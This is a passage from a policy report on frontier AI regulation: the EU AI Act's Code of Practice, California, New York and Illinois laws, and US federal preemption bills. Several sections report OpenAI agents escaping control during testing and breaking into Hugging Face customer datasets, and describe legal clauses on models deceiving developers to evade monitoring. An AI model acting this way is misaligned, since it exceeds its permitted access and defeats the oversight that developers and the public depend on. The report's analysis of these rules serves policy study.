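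Any case would have to deal with the Act's research exemption. Both incidents happened while the companies were testing models, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code's safety chapter covers such tests more clearly, since it commits signatories to manage risks throughout development, including before a model goes on sale. But Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code creates no new legal duties. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission may be unable to punish a signatory for breaking its promise about them.

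The exemption matters because some of the most dangerous moments may come before release. An AI agent that hacks a company from inside a laboratory does the same damage as one that a customer is using. If the Act does not apply inside the laboratory, it would cover neither of the incidents that have tested it so far.

Staff numbers also limit the AI Office's ability to check what companies submit. In July 2026 its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The lead drafters of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. A later study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The staff will also need the expertise to judge companies' plans, which most American meat inspectors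 lacked.

The incidents also show that signing the Code doesn't prove a company's practices are safe, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. It's too early to tell whether either company would have taken fewer precautions without the Code.

### What can raise the standard, and what can lower it

The Code can become stricter without anyone rewriting it, because many of its measures require at least the "state of the art". This requirement covers the framework as a whole, model tests, and methods of modelling and estimating risk. If one developer finds a better way to detect whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the others may soon have to use it or something as good. The EPA's "best available control technology" rule for factories works in much the same way.

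Stelling and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of how much such a rule could improve companies' risk management. A company that adopted the best practices of all its competitors would, by their calculation, earn a little over half of the available marks, about three times the median. The marks reflect one group's view of good risk management and can't be converted into an estimate of how much the chance of disaster would fall. Still, they suggest that companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

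SB 53 fines companies that break their own frameworks, which gives them an incentive to promise less. The Code's "state of the art" rule also weakens that incentive, because a framework that promised much less than competitors' would be hard to defend as state of the art. The rule is harder to enforce if all the leading companies cut back together. A known technique remains state of the art after companies stop using it, but the AI Office would have to show this from research instead of pointing to a competitor.

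The same rule may discourage some improvements, for the reason Weitzman gave. A developer that proves an expensive test is useful may have to run it on every later model. The Code reduces this disincentive by accepting a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and by recognising cheaper methods that work equally well.

The lead drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter's text regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. Reviews could make the steps more demanding, but only new legislation could add duties that the Act doesn't contain.

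Industry pressure has already weakened the Code's requirement for outside evaluation. The Act itself treats such evaluation as optional, but the Code's drafters wanted to require it before a model's release. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code keeps the requirement but lets a company skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators. The Code also appeared two months after its May 2025 deadline, a delay that Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* attributes to disagreements among those consulted.

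Delays have affected other parts of the Act much more. The Digital Omnibus amendments on AI, which are already law, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers manage workers, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over them.

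So far, the EU has kept the frontier rules while loosening or postponing others. One possible reason is that the frontier rules affect few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules would have applied to many European businesses.

### Testing the forecast of a Brussels effect

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in 2022, before ChatGPT led the EU to add rules for generative models to the Act. They expected some of the rules for high-risk systems to spread the most beyond the EU by companies' own choice, especially requirements that cost little per customer, make a product look better, or force developers to start a separate version early. They expected transparency rules, such as a required disclaimer at the start of a chatbot conversation, to spread little. The Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules, so the main part of their forecast remains untested.

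Their reasoning can still apply to frontier models. A company usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. It can't protect the model's weights from theft in Europe alone, and a test for dangerous abilities has the same result wherever the customer lives. If the AI Office's questions lead OpenAI to build a more secure testing environment, people everywhere will benefit. Reports and release dates are easier to vary by country. A company could send its risk report only to Brussels, or sell a model in the United States while still preparing the European paperwork.

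There is little public evidence that companies have done either. Leading developers now follow many of the procedures the Code describes, which fits the idea that companies use one safety process worldwide, but they had adopted many of them before the Code existed. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California's law shows that a company may write different documents for different governments, even if the same engineers run the same tests.

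It is also hard to tell whether companies are holding models back from Europe because of the Act. In September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. A model may also be unavailable there for reasons unrelated to European law. In June 2026, for example, the American government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

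There is more evidence on whether other governments copied the EU, and most of it suggests that influence ran in several directions. CSIS argues that European and American rules developed together, and that the same companies and many of the same experts were involved on both sides. Bengio supported an earlier California bill before he helped write the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned.

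The thresholds also suggest that American states weren't simply copying the EU. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. They also leave out some risks the EU covers, such as large-scale manipulation. Illinois has gone further than the EU by making outside evaluation a firm requirement.

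## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

No federal law yet overrides state AI rules, so American states have more freedom than EU members to make their rules stricter than their neighbours'. Three have used it to regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The three laws share most of their wording, which California adopted as a compromise after its governor rejected a stricter bill.

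### From SB 1047 to SB 315

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

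Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. SB 53 contains neither the ban nor the audit, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version" of it. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new model, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

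New York's legislature had passed its own strict bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

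Illinois followed on July 7, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald.

The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version that passed its first chamber.

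| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
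| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency's power to add duties | None | Can add reporting and publication duties | No general power |
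| City and county rules | Barred if adopted since January 1, 2025 | No bar | Barred |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Whether the standard is falling or rising

The enacted laws are weaker than the bills that the California and New York legislatures first passed. The most important provision removed was a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It would have let a court decide that a release was too dangerous, even if the company's own plan allowed it. Under all three enacted laws, the company chooses how much risk to accept.

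But each new law has been stricter than California's in some respects. New York shortened the reporting deadline, raised the penalty for repeat violations and created an office, funded by developers, to run the law. That office can require more disclosure without a new statute. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting a model's weights, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. Illinois kept New York's deadline and penalties, restored the whistleblower protection that New York had omitted, and added the audit. It did not copy the New York office's power to require more disclosure.

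The three states' laws share a common core that leaves the level of safety to companies, and the states have gradually added ways to check what companies do, so they have not converged on the weakest version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model as emerging. But three laws in less than a year are too few to establish a trend, and companies have not yet had to comply with two of them.

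Most states chose Virginia's weaker model over California's for their privacy laws. California's AI law, however, was already a compromise, so a state that wanted to lead on AI had to add to it.

Cities in California and Illinois can't add to their state's standard. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't require an audit that California doesn't. This probably matters little in practice, since few cities could supervise frontier developers, but it leaves the state solely responsible for raising the standard.

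The minimum is also lower for companies that are not yet large. A developer with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to write a framework. If it breaches these lighter duties, it doesn't face the penalties in any of the three laws, because those clauses apply only to large developers. An attorney general might still be able to use other laws against it. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could become very large before it faces the full duties.

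### The return of the outside audit

SB 1047 and early drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits, but neither California nor New York enacted the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists it among the provisions missing from New York's final text. California requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in each assessment. A company that used no outside evaluators would have to disclose that, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

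From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may limit note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

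The audit tests only whether a company kept its promises, not whether they were adequate. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, Gallagher argues that an auditor can learn little from checking compliance with a hollow plan. Gallagher proposes borrowing from financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting standards. The policy writer Dean Ball, by contrast, says SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher largely accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the companies to write them either.

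The Illinois audit could also help enforce the law in California. California's attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but first has to learn of the violation. If the company uses the same framework in both states, an audit report published in Illinois could supply the evidence. The greater chance of a fine also gives the company another reason to be careful about what it promises.

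Illinois lets a developer comply with its law by following an approved federal law instead, but to preserve the audit requirement, the federal law must require audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. California's similar provision covers only incident reports, so it has no comparable condition.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework can fall on a fairly careful company. Suppose a developer releases ten models or major updates a year. It wants to give outside testers two weeks with each one before release, and expects to manage this nine times out of ten. If it puts the plan in its framework and the attorney general wins the maximum penalty of $1 million for every lapse, it will pay an average of $1 million a year. A rival that never promised outside testing and never allows it would pay no penalty for the lack of testing.

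The law would then punish a company that tests nine of its ten models but not one that tests none. The first company could avoid the penalty by testing all ten, or by promising outside tests only "where appropriate", since a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it had broken such a promise.

The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in under half an hour. If keeping a promise meant a two-week delay that cost a developer $50 million in sales, the developer would save $49 million by breaking the promise and paying the maximum fine. The fine alone is too small to make a company keep an expensive promise, and probably too small to stop it from making one. Company lawyers may worry more about a court finding that the company broke the law, which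 could damage its reputation and help other people sue it.

Conditional promises create a different temptation. If a framework requires extra safeguards only when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company saves money by concluding that the model has not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said that its commitments had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A legal penalty for breaking such a promise would add to that pressure.

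Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. SB 53 requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But no official has to approve the change, and the law doesn't specify what counts as a good reason.

### Why a company might still promise more

Customers, employees and officials may respect a company more or less depending on the strength of the framework it publishes. The California legislature hoped for something like this. In its findings in SB 53, it mentioned recognising leading safety practices and claimed that greater transparency can advance accountability and competition. The response to the Toxics Release Inventory offers some support for that hope.

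Frameworks are harder to compare than pounds of chemicals. Stelling and colleagues' scores come closest to a ranking, but readers have to accept their criteria. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, has cited xAI's framework as an example of a sparse but compliant one. The law gives outsiders a document to criticise, but the company can ignore their criticism without breaking the law.

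A specific promise can also expose a company to more criticism than a vague one. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Critics could identify the first release as a breach only because xAI had published a number, and the company would have attracted less criticism if it had promised merely to "consider" honesty.

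The public also can't see some of the most useful information, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, along with the summaries that companies send the state about risks from models they use internally. The state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027, but these won't show which developer had the most incidents.

### Complaints about OpenAI's releases

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high", and the framework called for protections against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour in models with that rating.

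OpenAI replied that those protections were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows how much a company can gain from vague drafting, even if the vagueness is unintended.

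The Midas Project's second accusation, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that set risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the published reports on three releases between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

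OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducts under its framework, and of their results. OpenAI seems either to have assigned the tiers and left results out of its reports, or to have broken its framework by not assigning tiers. A court might still accept the older assessments as equivalent.

The four categories match those in the EU's Code of Practice, although California's law doesn't cover manipulation as a separate risk. OpenAI therefore appears to have written one document for both the EU and California. If so, California may be able to penalise the company for breaking some promises it made mainly to satisfy the EU.

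Companies also have some say over when they must produce a new report. SB 53 requires one for a new or "substantially modified" model, but it lets developers define "substantially modified" in their own frameworks. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied and that additional tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

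### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed a different gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The intruding agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers the omission a mistake.

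In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the hack. It was also about to spend heavily on stronger safeguards, and a company in that position gains if the law makes its rivals do the same, as in Puller's model.

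California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

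OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, far below SB 53's maximum penalty. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The more serious threats are an order to change how OpenAI tests its models and the loss of any profits from the alleged violations.

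California could bring this case because SB 53 adds to companies' duties under other laws rather than replacing them. A company can comply fully with a thin framework and still face a suit for endangering the public. One of the two main claims, that OpenAI misled people, depends on the company's assurances, so it gives other developers a reason to say less. The other, a nuisance claim, depends on the danger itself, so a company can't avoid it by promising less. If courts accept the nuisance claim, it could do more than SB 53 to make developers exceed their written plans.

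### A compute threshold that may miss the newest models

Many leading models may now fall below the three laws' threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 required fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a law about the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones, and this objection therefore also applies to the law he signed.

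The statutes count the operations used in the first training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose the first run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10^25. The total of 9.5 × 10^25 is just below the threshold. If the developer then trains the model with another 10^25 operations and releases it as an update, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the law covers the update.

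The definition doesn't mention computing that a developer uses on a separate model to produce training data. A company could use 5 × 10^26 operations to build a powerful model for internal use, and then use far less computing to train a second model on its answers and sell that one. The company would have to assess the risks of using the internal model, which would be covered, but the second model might not be covered even if it were nearly as capable.

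A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but its main duties apply only to its frontier models. If Anthropic calculated its computing figures the way the statute does, the law doesn't require it to publish a transparency report for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, or to cover them in its mandatory framework. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful competitor with an equally efficient training method could stop doing so.

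California has a procedure for identifying this problem but no quick way to fix it. The Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether a developer can know this before training begins. Developers can predict whether a model will cross a compute threshold because they plan their training runs, but outsiders can only estimate the compute used. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but a developer couldn't be sure whether a model was covered until it had trained and tested it.

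Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. New York's office must report each year from 2028 and Illinois's agency from 2029, and both may propose changes to their laws. New York's office can add reporting duties by itself, but the Act doesn't expressly let it change which models those duties apply to. California's department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A federal threshold could therefore influence California's even if Congress left state laws in place.

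## Proposals for a federal AI law, 2025 to 2026

A federal AI law could set minimum standards that states may exceed, or a ceiling that stops states from requiring more. Most proposals since 2025 would have set a ceiling, but they differ greatly in what they would require of companies in exchange. The first proposal required nothing, while the bills of summer 2026 would in some respects require more than any state does.

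### Attempts to stop state laws without replacing them

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems for ten years, which a later compromise cut to five. It would have put almost no federal rules in their place. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

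President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so in December 2025 Trump used one to direct federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline, by setting up a litigation task force. By late June, the Commerce Department still hadn't published the list of onerous laws that the funding threat depended on.

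The task force's first success was against Colorado's law on algorithmic bias. xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. The state has since replaced the law with a milder one. Because Colorado had already agreed to a pause, the court's order is little evidence of how courts would treat a frontier safety law. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department relied on a private company to bring this one.

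In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep their general laws against fraud and their child protection laws, and could still decide how their own agencies use AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The next major bill made the same distinction between developing AI and using it.

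### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would impose federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year ceiling on state laws. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her that a federal law was needed.

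The draft copied parts of California's SB 53 almost word for word. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The draft went further than any state on audits. Illinois auditors will check whether a company kept its promises, while federally licensed auditors under the draft would also judge, every six months, whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a sparse one.

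In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. This restriction would not cover injury lawsuits, general laws or rules about how people use AI. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and listed two other California laws, on training data and watermarks, as wholly or partly preempted. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* noted that the draft made no distinction between federalized and preempted laws. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, but state legislatures could not add to them.

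Nobody knew exactly how many laws the draft would displace, because no earlier preemption statute used the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock (2026) predicts in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would look at what a state law does rather than how the legislature worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

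In Roll Call, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would turn the floor set by state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". He is right that the draft would have limited the states' powers, but its audit requirement would have been stricter than the states' own. The industry group NetChoice instead objected that "aggressive" audits could expose trade secrets.

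The three-year limit was meant to force Congress to return to the subject, but it might not have done so. Roll Call reports that after three years the draft would also have ended the authority of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that would license the auditors. If Congress then failed to agree, states would regain their powers just as federal supervision of the audits ended. Congress could also extend the ceiling, as it did in 2003 when it made permanent a temporary bar on some state credit-reporting rules.

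### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
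| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed body assess, at least every six months, whether safeguards are adequate |

The spending test would close a gap in the state laws. A start-up that has spent $3 billion on AI but earns only $100 million a year doesn't have to write a framework in California, but it would under this bill. The bill also defines a critical incident more broadly than California does, to include any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would therefore probably have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

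Unlike any state law, the bill also includes a test of how much risk is acceptable. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits. Its expected harm is $1 billion, so it would pass easily on a simple reading of the test. A highly profitable model could therefore pass even if it were quite dangerous.

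A developer that failed the test wouldn't necessarily have to change anything. It would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and would then have to send the assessor's opinion of that response to the Commerce Department. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing an assessment or misreporting its response, but the bill has no express penalty for rejecting the assessor's advice. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that this lets the company make the initial decision to release a dangerous model.

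The government could intervene only if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", in which case the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds by any other route.

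#### What states would lose

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the three existing state laws as targets, but the bill doesn't define "new", so a state could argue that the duties in its existing law survive.

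States would keep more power than the list suggests. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, so California's and Illinois's whistleblower laws would probably survive, and the bill has no such protections of its own. California could still sue OpenAI under its general consumer protection and nuisance laws. The bill's text alone might even allow a state to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting duty. A company would probably argue that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme, much as Honda argued successfully in *Geier*.

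The preemption clause covers more models than the federal duty to report safety incidents. It bars states from requiring incident reports for any "AI model", while the federal duty covers only models above 10^26 operations. States therefore couldn't require a developer to report losing control of a smaller model, and federal law wouldn't require it either. Many of the newest models may be below that threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could bring more efficient models under the law.

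The bill would also limit state rules before the federal duties began. If it became law on July 1, 2027, states would lose their powers that day, and Illinois couldn't go ahead with the audits due to begin in January 2028. The first federal compliance audits wouldn't be due until July 2028. Assessments of whether safeguards were adequate would begin a year after the department licensed the first organisation able to do them. If it did so in mid-2028, the largest developers wouldn't need an assessment until mid-2029. ARI thinks the market for assessors will take years to develop.

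### The Senate draft and the November outlines

A Senate proposal might set a higher minimum than either House bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

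Two outlines from November 2026 would instead keep stricter state laws in force, making the federal standard a floor. Trahan wrote one, and the other came from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. This was a large change for Trahan, who had co-written both of the summer's proposals for a federal ceiling.

Even a federal law that sets only minimum standards needs a rule for deciding which state laws are stricter. A state might require audits twice as often as federal law but let auditors see fewer documents. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and that choice would determine whether the state's law survived.

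### A stricter state audit in 2028

Suppose that in March 2028 New York requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor four times a year to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The table shows what would happen to that duty under each proposal. It assumes the moratorium passed in July 2025 and Congress enacted one of the later bills on July 1, 2027.

| Proposal | New York's audit duty |
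|---|---|
| Moratorium | Unenforceable until 2030 or 2035, with no federal audit in its place |
| Executive order of December 2025 | In force unless a court blocks it, though New York might lose broadband money |
| White House framework of March 2026 | In force, because the framework is only a request to Congress; a law based on it would probably bar the duty |
| Great American AI Act | Barred until July 2030, with federal audits every six months instead |
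| FRONTIER Act | Barred with no end date, with federal assessments of adequacy for very large developers only |
| Senate draft | Probably barred, depending on the final text |
| November outlines | In force, if it counts as stricter than the federal rule |

The FRONTIER Act would leave some companies with a weaker audit than New York wanted. New York's law would cover a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue, but that developer would fall below the federal threshold for a "very large" developer. Its federal auditor would therefore check only whether it had followed its own framework.

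### The case for one national standard

Obernolte argues that developers need "clear rules of the road", and his cosponsor Scott Peters warns of a "fifty-state patchwork" (quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). The patchwork is still small for frontier developers, since only three states have laws covering them and most of the wording matches. Cost alone is also a weak reason for a uniform law. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit, the total would be 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year. Uniformity would matter more if state laws began to conflict, for example if one state made companies publish test results that another treated as too dangerous to release.

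Expertise is a stronger argument for federal action. Bullock, who supports state frontier laws, doubts that any state could run a complex audit system for companies based elsewhere. Illinois gave its agency no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and developers will choose and pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of any that approve unsafe models. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million.

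National security is another argument for a federal law, because state officials can't easily judge classified evidence about what a foreign government might do with a stolen model. Bullock describes the export controls on Anthropic's Fable model as an improvised response under laws written for other purposes. A federal statute could set out in advance when the government may intervene and how a company can appeal.

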